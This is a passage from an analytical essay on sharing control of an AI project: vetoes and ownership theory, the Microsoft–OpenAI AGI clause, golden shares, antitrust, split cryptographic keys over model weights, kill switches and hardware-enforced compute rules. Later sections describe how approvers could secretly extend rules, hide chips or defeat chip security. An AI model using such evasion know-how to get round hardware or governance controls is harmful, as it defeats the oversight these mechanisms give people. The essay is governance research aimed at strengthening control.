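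Absolute vetoes are dangerous when they let one partner prolong a harm that is already happening, such as by refusing to shut down a faulty model. The case for them is therefore strongest where the partners can still change their minds after a refusal.

A partner with an absolute veto still cannot force the others to stay. Forethought recounts that when some GATT members objected to parts of the planned WTO, the major powers withdrew from GATT and signed a new treaty. The objectors had to sign too or lose the benefits of membership with those powers. Partners in an AI project could do the same if they had the chips, the researchers and a copy of the weights. A partner that relies on an absolute veto would therefore need some control over who can copy the model.

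## Ownership, contracts and the decisions they leave open

Partners can write a contract about who may copy the model, but it will be what economists call incomplete. It will cover only the situations they thought of, and a firm that signed an AI partnership in 2019 could not have listed the products it would be selling five years later. Even when partners foresee a question, they may be unable to write the answer in terms a court can apply. For example, a judge who cannot evaluate the tests cannot enforce a clause that says "C must test the model adequately."

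Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the right to make the decisions that a contract leaves open. They call this the residual control right. If State A owns the data centres and has promised them to Firm C until December, A decides how to use them in January. Hart and John Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, stress the owner's power to exclude others from the asset, which amounts to a veto over their use of it.

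### Why a partner may refuse to invest

Suppose C can spend $6 million training its researchers to use A's data centres more effectively, which would add $10 million to the value of the project. The investment is worth making, since the partners gain $4 million overall. But once C has spent the money, A can refuse access to the machines until C agrees to new terms. If they then split the $10 million evenly, C receives $5 million and loses $1 million overall. C can foresee this, so it does not invest.

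Economists call A's tactic hold-up. It also hurts A, which would have received $5 million without spending anything. If a court could verify C's spending, A could solve the problem by paying $2 million of the cost in advance, which would leave C with a profit of $1 million and A with $3 million. This is harder when the investment is the researchers' effort and attention, which outsiders cannot measure.

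Changing who owns the data centres could also solve the problem. If C owned them, it could use its researchers' new skills without A's permission and keep the full $10 million, so it would invest. But A may have a similar opportunity, such as spending $6 million to train its own engineers, which would also add $10 million. The partner that does not own the data centres recovers only half of what it adds, so it does not invest. Under joint ownership, each partner needs the other's consent to use the machines, so both recover only half and neither invests. The project gains $4 million if either partner is the sole owner and nothing if they own the data centres jointly.

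Hart and Moore's original theory therefore implies that parties should avoid joint ownership. Giving A a veto over C's data centres weakens C's incentive to invest without strengthening A's, since A recovers half with or without the veto.

Sometimes the partner with the less valuable investment should be the owner. If training A's engineers added $14 million, A would recover $7 million without owning anything, so it would invest either way. C should then own the data centres, because only C's investment depends on ownership.

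Some evidence for the theory comes from American trucking. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, George Baker and Thomas Hubbard (2004) found that after firms fitted trucks with computers that recorded how people drove them, fewer drivers owned their trucks. Ownership had given drivers a reason to look after the vehicle, and firms needed that incentive less once they could check the driving. Partners in an AI project might likewise care less about who owns a data centre if they could all verify what it was computing, though a training run is harder to judge than a driver's speed.

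Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1999) questioned the theory's foundations in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. Partners who cannot describe future decisions may still be able to predict what the results would be worth to them. In principle, a contract that required them to report those values later and penalised false reports would then work as well as a complete one. But such contracts are rare, and partners who can renegotiate may not carry out the penalties.

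### When a mutual veto is the best form of ownership

The case against joint ownership rested on the assumption that each partner's investment produced knowledge held by its own staff. In an AI project, much of the work goes into the model weights. Suppose A and C can each spend $4 million on improvements that add $10 million to the value of the weights. If C is the sole owner, it can keep A's improvement and exclude A, so A would recover nothing and doesn't invest. If they own the weights jointly, neither can use the improved model without the other's consent. Each recovers $5 million of the value it adds, so both invest and the project gains $12 million instead of $6 million. Hart's *Firms, Contracts, and Financial Structure* (1995) recognises this exception for improvements built into the asset itself. The exception holds only if neither partner has a secret copy of the weights.

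Joint ownership gives each partner a veto, which can help partners who deal with each other repeatedly by increasing what they lose if they fall out, as Maija Halonen showed in *Reputation and the Allocation of Ownership* (2002). Suppose that A and C can each spend $6 million a year training staff, adding $10 million, as in the first example. If they trust each other to invest and share evenly, each makes $4 million a year. If one of them cheats, trust ends. Under joint ownership, neither then invests, so each has $4 million a year to lose. If C owned everything, it would still make $4 million a year alone, so it would lose nothing by cheating. A could offer C more than half to keep it honest, but together they would have only $4 million a year to lose, instead of $8 million under joint ownership.

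*A Theory of Joint Asset Ownership* (Hongbin Cai, 2003) gives another reason for joint ownership, based on partners' outside options. A partner that can use the assets alone may put effort into work that would benefit it after the partnership ends. If that work requires consent, the partner has more reason to concentrate on the joint project. Cai finds that joint ownership can be best when the two kinds of effort compete for the same time and money, as they probably do when researchers are scarce.

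A partnership may therefore want different owners for different assets, such as joint ownership of the weights and a single owner for each data centre. However, all these results concern incentives to invest, and a partner with strong incentives to improve the model may still be too eager to release it.

### Formal and real authority

The right to decide gives less control to someone who doesn't know what the options are. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). In their model, a principal has formal authority, and both the principal and an agent can investigate the options. Some options are disastrous, so neither will choose blindly. If the principal learns enough, it picks the option it prefers. If only the agent does, the principal approves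 whatever the agent recommends, and the agent has real authority.

Suppose the states in a shared project are the principal and C, which employs the researchers, is the agent. They must choose a design for the next model. C's favourite design is worth $10 million to C, and the states' favourite is worth $5 million to C. The states have a 60% chance of finding their favourite themselves. C can find its own favourite with probability e, at a cost of 5e² million dollars.

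If the states keep the right to overrule C, its work matters only in the 40% of cases where the states have learned nothing. C then does best to work until it has a 40% chance of success. If the states give C the final decision, it does best to work until that chance reaches 70%.

Whether the states should give up the decision depends on how much they like what C would choose. The table assumes their own favourite is worth $10 million to them.

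| Value of C's favourite to the states | States can overrule C | C decides |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $6.8 million | $5.3 million |
| $9 million | $7.4 million | $8.1 million |

They do better by letting C decide when C's preferred option is worth more than about $7.8 million to them. That is probably true for the choice of programming tools or chip layout, but probably not for the length of safety testing, because C wants a much shorter test than State B does.

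The states could also promise to defer to C while keeping the right to overrule it. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy (1999) point out that only the reputation of the principal, here the states, backs such a promise. C would have to believe that the states would keep their word even when they strongly disliked its choice.

Real authority can also come from people's freedom to leave. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days.

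### Control that changes hands

A contract can also assign control to one partner now and another later. Aghion and Patrick Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, consider a founder who enjoys running a company and an investor who cares only about money. The founder might keep a failing company going, while the investor might break up a promising one. In some cases the best contract leaves the founder in control until a stated event, such as a missed debt payment, transfers control to the investor.

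Venture capitalists use such terms widely. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, 2003) examined 213 investments in 119 companies. The contracts often gave investors full control if the company did badly and gave founders more control as it did better.

For this to work, a court must be able to tell whether the event has happened, neither side should be able to fake it, and it has to happen when the other party would make better decisions. A missed payment meets these three conditions reasonably well, but Microsoft and OpenAI found that the arrival of AGI does not.

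### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2024). This arrangement resembles Aghion and Bolton's, except that the investor loses its rights when the company succeeds. Microsoft would profit from ordinary products, while the nonprofit would control AGI as a technology too important to leave to a commercial licence.

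The announcement described AGI as mastering more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 36-page contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The contract defined AGI differently, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A court would have trouble deciding what counts as "most" work, or how to measure a system that was better than people at a task but less reliable.

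Under this version, once Microsoft had paid for data centres, OpenAI could demand better terms by threatening to declare AGI and withhold the models that made them valuable. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. But Microsoft could also hurt OpenAI, which had no other cloud provider at first. Even in 2026, OpenAI warned potential investors that it relied on Microsoft for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*.

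A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial test for AGI. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the report to documents that OpenAI gave investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the old definition and notes that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

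The new test gave Microsoft some protection by putting a declaration years away, but the "ability" to generate profits is a forecast, and OpenAI still made the decision. The test also failed to serve the clause's original purpose, because a system that could help someone make a pandemic virus but earned little would remain under Microsoft's licence.

### An expert panel and then fixed dates

In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure its for-profit business. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion in investment if it did not finish by the end of the year. Microsoft could therefore put that investment at risk by withholding its agreement.

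The terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but apparently do not let the panel make one itself. Microsoft secured rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI independently. In return, it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

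A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, the revenue-sharing agreement and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. This gave OpenAI a reason to want verification and Microsoft a reason to oppose it. The Decoder pointed out that the companies had not named the panel's members or published its criteria.

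OpenAI could also gain by waiting to declare AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before a declaration, it had to keep its models below limits on computing power. These limits were well above the size of the leading systems of the time, so they would matter only later.

Even this more detailed contract was open to dispute. The October terms reserved OpenAI's API products, which let other companies' software use its models, for Microsoft's cloud, Azure, but non-API products could run anywhere. In February 2026, OpenAI made Amazon the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents. Foley (2026) recounts in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. The joint statement OpenAI (2026) published on 27 February described Microsoft's exclusive right as covering "stateless"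 APIs, which keep no memory between requests. The October announcement had not distinguished between stateless and other APIs.

The same statement confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later, on 27 April, the companies replaced the main AGI conditions with dates. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but OpenAI may now license them to others and sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley conclude from those words that the AGI clause is gone. The announcement does not mention the confidential research methods, so it is unclear whether the panel still matters for them.

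| Terms | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, subject to the $100 billion test | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if the panel agreed | Exclusivity, revenue share and research access would end |
| April 2026 | Nobody, for the licence and payments | Nothing, since the licence and payments have fixed end dates |

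Reports of a further change in July 2026 almost certainly describe the April change late. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote on 28 July that the companies had revised their partnership again, and *MS-OpenAI Partnership Rewrite Ends Exclusivity, Azure Primary* refers to a July amendment. But the terms Malik lists are all in the April announcement, and there is no sign of a separate July change.

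Fixed dates prevent most of the earlier tactics, because neither company can bring 2032 forward by making an announcement. Their weakness is that they bear no relation to what the models can do. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2027, Microsoft can use it for five years. As 2032 approaches, OpenAI will also gain leverage over any Microsoft products that still depend on its models. Microsoft has time to prepare by building its own models and using those of competitors such as Anthropic.

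The history fits a pattern in biotechnology, another industry where small research firms depend on rich partners. *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) studied 200 contracts and found that research firms kept more control when they had more money. *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) found that alliances did worse when research firms signed away most control while funding was scarce. The partners were especially likely to renegotiate these deals if funding improved. OpenAI's position similarly improved as it found other investors and cloud providers.

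### Selling shares to the world

Unlike a licence between two companies, shares can give thousands of people and dozens of governments a stake in the same project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes developing AGI in one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy. The host state, presumably the United States, would regulate these companies without owning them. Bostrom argues that existing property law is quicker to use than a new treaty, and may be more trustworthy.

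The company could separate profits from votes by issuing three classes of share. Every share would earn the same profit, but a class A share would carry one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties.

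Bostrom gives the votes per share only as an illustration, but they would concentrate control quickly. If 90% of the shares are class A, 9.9% class B and 0.1% class C, each class has about a third of the votes. If class C rises to 0.3% and class B falls to 9.7%, class C has 62% of the votes. A foreign government might own 20% of the company, the limit Bostrom suggests for any one country, and have almost no influence.

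Shareholders also don't usually decide the questions partners in an AI project would care about most. Under Delaware corporate law, which governs many large American companies because they are incorporated there, directors manage the business. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on matters such as mergers and changes to the charter. A government that wanted a vote on releasing model weights would need a special clause in the charter.

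Bostrom describes the relationship between company and host state as "a kind of dual veto", because the company can decline to build something and the government can forbid it. This may be safer than a nationalised project, where the government could proceed without anyone else's consent. Bostrom also argues that ownership would be less unequal under the company model. A project owned by the United States alone would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is complete inequality, he puts such a project at 0.96, even if all Americans had equal shares, and global stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and stock ownership would leave most poor people with nothing. The company model would also reward founders and early investors, including any who had taken reckless risks, though governments could tax them.

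### The host state's power to take over

The company's veto is less secure than the host state's, because it depends on law that the state can change. The state could nationalise the company, impose a special tax or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom takes this danger seriously and thinks an AGI company might be more vulnerable than an arms manufacturer, because it could make enormous profits while employing few people.

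The host can also take less drastic steps, such as stopping the company from selling its best models abroad while leaving the foreign shareholders' property untouched. The shareholders would still receive dividends, but their countries would lose access to the technology. Bostrom accepts that rivals such as China might therefore keep their own AGI projects even if they held many shares.

The paper suggests several protections. The government could pledge to respect the company's independence, ideally in laws and treaties. The company could put data centres and copies of the weights in other countries, and other states could hold remote switches over the American data centres. Wide share ownership might help too, because rich and influential Americans would lose money if their government seized the company.

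These protections are in tension with the government's other job of stopping the company from doing something dangerous. Weights stored abroad are harder for the United States to seize, but also harder for it to secure or delete in an emergency. The parties would also need to agree on what counts as a seizure. A two-year ban on deployment might be a sensible precaution or a way to ruin foreign investors. No treaty could list every case in advance, so the agreement between the company and its host country would be incomplete, as the contract between the partners is.

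Rapid progress towards superintelligence would make this worse. Bostrom expects that regulation could not keep pace, and that much would depend on the values and competence of a few people in key positions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, those people would have the real authority. Bostrom suggests placing government representatives inside the company or setting up an oversight board, which would give the government better information but also more opportunities to interfere.

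### Golden shares

A state that wants to block only certain decisions can ask for a golden share, a special share that carries a veto over a list of company decisions but need not carry any right to profits. Britain used golden shares in the 1980s to prevent unwanted takeovers of companies it had privatised. They protected the companies only as long as the government wished. In 1989 the government gave up its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar early, and Ford bought the company.

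The best-known recent case is US Steel. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025 for about $14.9 billion, the US government received a golden share without buying any ordinary shares. The company needs the consent of President Trump, or of the Treasury and Commerce departments after he leaves office, to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer jobs abroad, close certain plants or cut a promised investment of about $11 billion. The government can also appoint a director.

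In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. According to the Wall Street Journal, the commerce secretary told the company that the government would use the golden share to prevent this, and US Steel reversed its decision. The company had not planned to formally close the plant, which suggests that a government may read its list of vetoes broadly. Nippon Steel is also exposed to hold-up, because it must spend the $11 billion while the government can refuse later changes to the business.

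A golden share in an AI company could let a government veto publication of the weights, a sale to foreign owners or a move of data centres abroad. The host state could use it to block these faster than by passing a law or proving a violation. A foreign state would need the share more, because it otherwise has no veto, but its veto would be less secure, since it would have to rely on the host's courts to enforce it.

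European law limits golden shares because they can discourage investment from other EU countries. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA, but in 2002 it had accepted Belgium's powers over two gas companies. Belgium could object only to decisions about specific strategic assets, it had to act within a short deadline and give reasons, and a court could review its objections. Similar limits in an AI company's charter would reassure investors.

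### Vetoes between competitors

Two competing AI companies could also give each other a veto over the release of dangerous models, though this may be illegal under American antitrust law. A company can slow down on its own, but the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise not to release a model without a rival's consent closely resembles an agreement to limit supply.

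On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

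Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since several executives can hold the same opinion independently. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to regulate them. A written mutual veto would be much easier to challenge in court, because plaintiffs would not have to prove that an agreement existed.

The companies could reply that their agreement protected the public, but the Supreme Court rejected this defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Engineers had justified a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous and left any exception to Congress.

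Courts are more tolerant of restrictions that a legitimate joint venture needs, such as the limits on how Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology under the 2025 terms. Two companies that jointly train a model could probably give each other a veto over its release. They would have much more trouble defending a mutual veto over models they had built separately, though that kind of veto would do the most to slow a race.

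A government could hold the veto instead, or Congress could authorise the agreement. In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most who answered opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might make it safe to share test results or agree on common tests, but it would probably not protect an agreement that let one company stop a competitor's launch.

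## Vetoes enforced by chips and cryptographic keys

Partners who do not trust each other to honour a written veto can build one into the equipment, so that it runs only with their consent. Britain and the United States did this with nuclear missiles in the late 1950s.

### Dual keys and coded locks

In February 1958 the United States agreed to station Thor missiles in Britain. British crews would operate the 60 missiles, American officers would keep control of the warheads, and any launch would need a joint decision by the two governments. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, describe how a pair of keys gave each government "a physical veto". A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each officer took orders through their own country's chain of command.

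The British veto was stronger than the American one. Only one American took part in each launch, on a base full of British personnel. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed a missile alone, though nothing suggests that any crew considered it. They find it virtually inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then had to correct the fault in all the missiles.

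The wish for speed also weakened the arrangement. The original plan was to store the warheads separately, so preparing a launch would have taken 24 to 57 hours. With the warheads already fitted, the missiles could be ready in 15 minutes, and in May 1960 it was decided to fit them. The US secretary of state, Christian Herter, was warned that this made exclusive American custody meaningless. If holding one of two keys counted as custody, Britain could claim it too.

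A coded lock lets someone exercise a veto from far away. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), President Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. A locked weapon would not work until someone entered a number, and the United States could choose which level of command held that number. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, expected the locks to stop a deranged individual and to deter troops from using the weapons without permission. But the locks could not fully protect a weapon that an ally or enemy had seized. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

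According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to European allies until plans for the locks were under way, partly for fear of "an Ally Seizing a Weapon". Italy wanted control over the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory. The locks did not give Italy that control, because only the United States had the codes. A host country could block a launch only if its own forces operated the missile or aircraft.

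### Splitting a key

Cryptography can divide a key among several partners. Suppose State A, State B and Firm C have encrypted a model and want any two of them to be able to open it together, but none to be able to open it alone. The key is a secret number, here 7. A dealer picks another number at random, say 5, and draws a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 5 with each step.

| Partner | Position on the line | Share |
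|---|---|---|
| State A | One step | 12 |
| State B | Two steps | 17 |
| Firm C | Three steps | 22 |

If A and B compare their shares, they can see that the line rises by 5 per step and trace it back to 7. A alone knows only one point, and a line through one point can start anywhere. Adi Shamir published this method, known as secret sharing, in 1979. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic based on remainders, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. To require three partners, the dealer uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and the same idea works for any k-of-n rule.

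The dealer briefly knows the whole key, but the partners can avoid this by generating their shares jointly. They also have to plan for lost shares. Under a 6-of-9 rule, the project can lose three shares and still open the model, but under a 9-of-9 rule, one lost share locks everyone out, just as a permanent veto would.

### Forethought's split weights and kill switches

Under Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the nine founding states, six would have to cooperate to decrypt them, so any four could prevent it. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. In practice the founders would probably split the key and leave the weights in one encrypted file, since a key is much smaller than the weights of a large model. They would then need copies of that file in several countries. If the only copy were in an American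 data centre, six other founders could assemble the key but would have no file to decrypt.

The rule for using the key does not match the plan's voting rule. The United States can veto major decisions in a vote, but it holds only one of the key's nine shares. Six smaller founders could decrypt a model against the United States' wishes, and four could block decryption for a routine use that the United States is entitled to decide on alone.

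The founders could fix the first problem by splitting the key twice. They would first divide it into two parts, both needed for decryption, and give one to the United States. They would then split the other part among the remaining eight founders so that any five could reconstruct it. Decryption would then require the United States and five others, which matches the founders' test for major decisions and still prevents the United States from acting alone. The second problem is harder, because decrypting the model makes it available for every purpose at once.

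The plan's kill switches are meant for a model that is already running, but Forethought does not specify how many of the founding countries' leaders must agree to use them. Requiring all nine to agree would let the United States block a shutdown meant to restrain it, while letting any one leader act alone would risk shutdowns over false alarms.

Forethought offers a milder version in case the United States rejects shared switches, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. If ownership followed equity, each smaller founder could destroy about 2% of the chips, and all eight together about 15%. The United States could carry on with the rest, unless the countries hosting the other half of the data centres also cut off the power. Destroying chips is expensive for the owner, so the threat would be believable only after a serious breach.

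### After decryption

A split key controls only the first decryption of the model. To run a model, chips need the weights in readable form. If the operator can copy them at that point, the founders cannot withdraw their consent, because encrypting the original again does not affect the copy and a kill switch cannot disable a copy on someone else's machines. Founders who agree to decrypt a model for a month's trial may therefore be giving the operator permanent access to it.

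The developer has even earlier access. The weights change throughout training, so the developer may have them in readable form for months before there is a finished model to lock.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements that would reduce the danger. The weights would stay encrypted until they were inside the AI chip, and the chip would encrypt its data again before sending it out. The chip would also run only code with an authorised cryptographic signature, so whoever signs the code would decide what the chip can run. If an American company signed alone, it could approve a program that exports the weights, and the founders' shares of the key would protect very little. The partners would therefore need joint control of the signature too.

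### Chips that obey jointly signed rules

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested that two laboratories worried about each other's risk-taking might give each other some control over how they used their AI. The simplest form of shared control is a computer that needs passwords from several people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applied the idea to large training runs, which would start only when all the required parties had signed. It also noted that the parties need to know enough about a run to judge it, but the details may be trade secrets.

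A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would apply rules that the partners had signed in advance, avoiding the delay of asking for a signature on every run. It is a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that checks the chip's work, can prove facts about that work to outsiders, and can block it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes possible rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model or a requirement to stop training if the model's abilities pass a threshold.

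Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out who would write the rules. They start with a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, whose public keys the manufacturer builds into each processor. The rules are part of the processor's firmware (its built-in software), which can be replaced only with a version that every approver has signed. Smaller states could share one approver's seat.

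Each approver can therefore veto any new rule. If the old rules stay in force until the approvers replace them, the veto favours whoever is most relaxed about risk. Aarne and Petrie expect looser rules as the number of approvers grows, since a larger group is more likely to include someone with a high tolerance for risk.

Aarne and Petrie propose that each version of the rules expire after a limited time, for example three months. The chip then locks down unless its owner has installed a new version. Without this deadline, a state could delay an update until its rivals had installed theirs, and meanwhile do what the new rules forbid.

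The deadline changes the default from "the current rules continue" to "nothing runs". If State B and Firm C were both approvers, B could refuse to sign anything that required less than eight months of testing, and C could refuse anything that required more than one month. The outcome would then depend on which of them could better afford a lockdown. If C lost $10 million a month in sales and B lost $1 million, C would probably give way first. The most dangerous case is an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because by refusing every update it could disable everyone else's chips and keep working.

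**Extension by some of the approvers.** To prevent this kind of hold-up, Aarne and Petrie would let a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules, so that these remain the default if there is no agreement on new ones. But if too few signatures are required, an approver could cheat by publicly agreeing to stricter rules, then secretly signing an extension of the old ones for some of its own data centres. The table shows the trade-off between hold-up and cheating for five approvers.

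| Signatures needed to extend | Fewest approvers who can force a lockdown | Fewest who can secretly extend the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last two columns add up to six in every row, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. With only three approvers, even a majority rule lets any two make demands of the third by threatening a lockdown. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage because a group could use it to insist on more safety or a fairer division of the benefits.

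Technical checks could make secret extensions harder. Chips could prove which version they were running, although a government might hide some chips and claim they had been lost in transit. Approvers could also keep their signing keys in devices that number every signature, so nobody could sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

When the rules expire, the chip could fall back on a restrictive baseline instead of locking down completely. The baseline would always allow small computations, and might also allow uses the authorities had already approved, such as running a model they had found safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. An approver who refused to sign could still stop frontier research, but could not switch off a hospital's software. The baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology, and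 Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept losing frontier research indefinitely.

The partners could replace unanimous approval of new rules with a k-of-n vote, possibly giving some states more votes than others. A majority might then use the rules against a minority, for instance by slowing down a type of chip used mainly in one country. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to demand enough votes to block new rules. That takes n − k + 1 votes, not n − k as they state. If seven of nine votes are needed to pass a rule, two opponents still leave seven in favour, so blocking takes three.

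Chips could be designed to accept only rule updates that loosen restrictions, so their owners would not have to fear an abusive update. After a serious accident, for example, governments might ban all large computations and then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Vetoing an exception would keep the original ban in place, which favors the most cautious approver. But nobody could later close a loophole in the original rules or extend the ban to small computations, which better algorithms may eventually make dangerous.

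The next table compares the main designs, again with five approvers.

| Design | If the approvers agree on nothing | Approvers needed to stop frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules never expire | Current rules continue | Five, by signing a ban |
| Rules expire and chips lock | All work stops | One |
| Three of five can extend the rules | Current rules continue if three sign | Three |
| Rules expire and a baseline applies | Small and approved uses continue | One |
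| Four of five approve updates, and chips lock | All work stops | Two |

### Accepting a universal veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each approver keep the power to stop everything. They reason that advanced AI could affect everyone and might threaten human survival, so perhaps it should go ahead only if all the major parties consent. This would work best if research and everyday use ran on different chips. Approvers could then veto the use of research chips, while the chips that run existing services would stay at a baseline.

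When unanimity is required to change existing rules, the approver least worried about AI can keep loose rules in place. Under a universal veto, research stops by default instead, so the most worried approver can keep it stopped. A state that is behind in AI could also use its veto just to make the leaders wait. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that such a system could give every veto holder enormous power, and that well-meant vetoes have blocked progress towards the goals they were supposed to serve.

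Separating research from everyday use may also be difficult. A deployed model that writes code or designs experiments can do research on chips meant for ordinary services. The baseline would have to limit both the training of new models on those chips and what existing models do there.

### Would two rivals keep the agreement?

A chip can enforce a rule only until someone defeats its security. Aarne and Petrie therefore ask whether two rival states would want to cheat if they could. In their model, each state gets a value of 1 if the agreement holds. If either state cheats, both start racing. With probability d, the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI, and both get nothing. Otherwise, the state that cheated first wins with probability p. The winner gets W, and the loser gets nothing.

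Cheating first is therefore worth W × (1 − d) × p on average, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie suppose that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the agreement (W) and that the risk of catastrophe (d) is at least 10%. At those limits, cheating is worth 1.35 × p, which exceeds the value of the agreement only if the first cheater's chance of winning (p) is above 74%.

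The paper's main text puts the limit at 75%, but at that figure cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125, slightly more than keeping the agreement. The main text also gives the value of winning as "≥ 1.5", which should be "≤ 1.5" for the argument to work. The appendix gives the level of danger above which cheating is never worthwhile as 1/W, but it should be 1 − 1/W. If winning is worth 1.5, a 33% risk of catastrophe is enough to deter even a state that is certain to win, not the 67% that the printed formula gives.

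The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. The table gives the chance of winning above which cheating pays.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | One-in-three risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a small head start makes cheating attractive at a 10% risk. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would put W between 2 and 10. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between such a state and one that cares little for further gains. Their 10% is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure because the survey estimates already included the chance that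 governments would cooperate.

The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would presumably prefer defeat to extinction, and Aarne and Petrie accept that this makes cheating more tempting. If losing is worth 0.3, for example, the limit falls from 74% to 68%.

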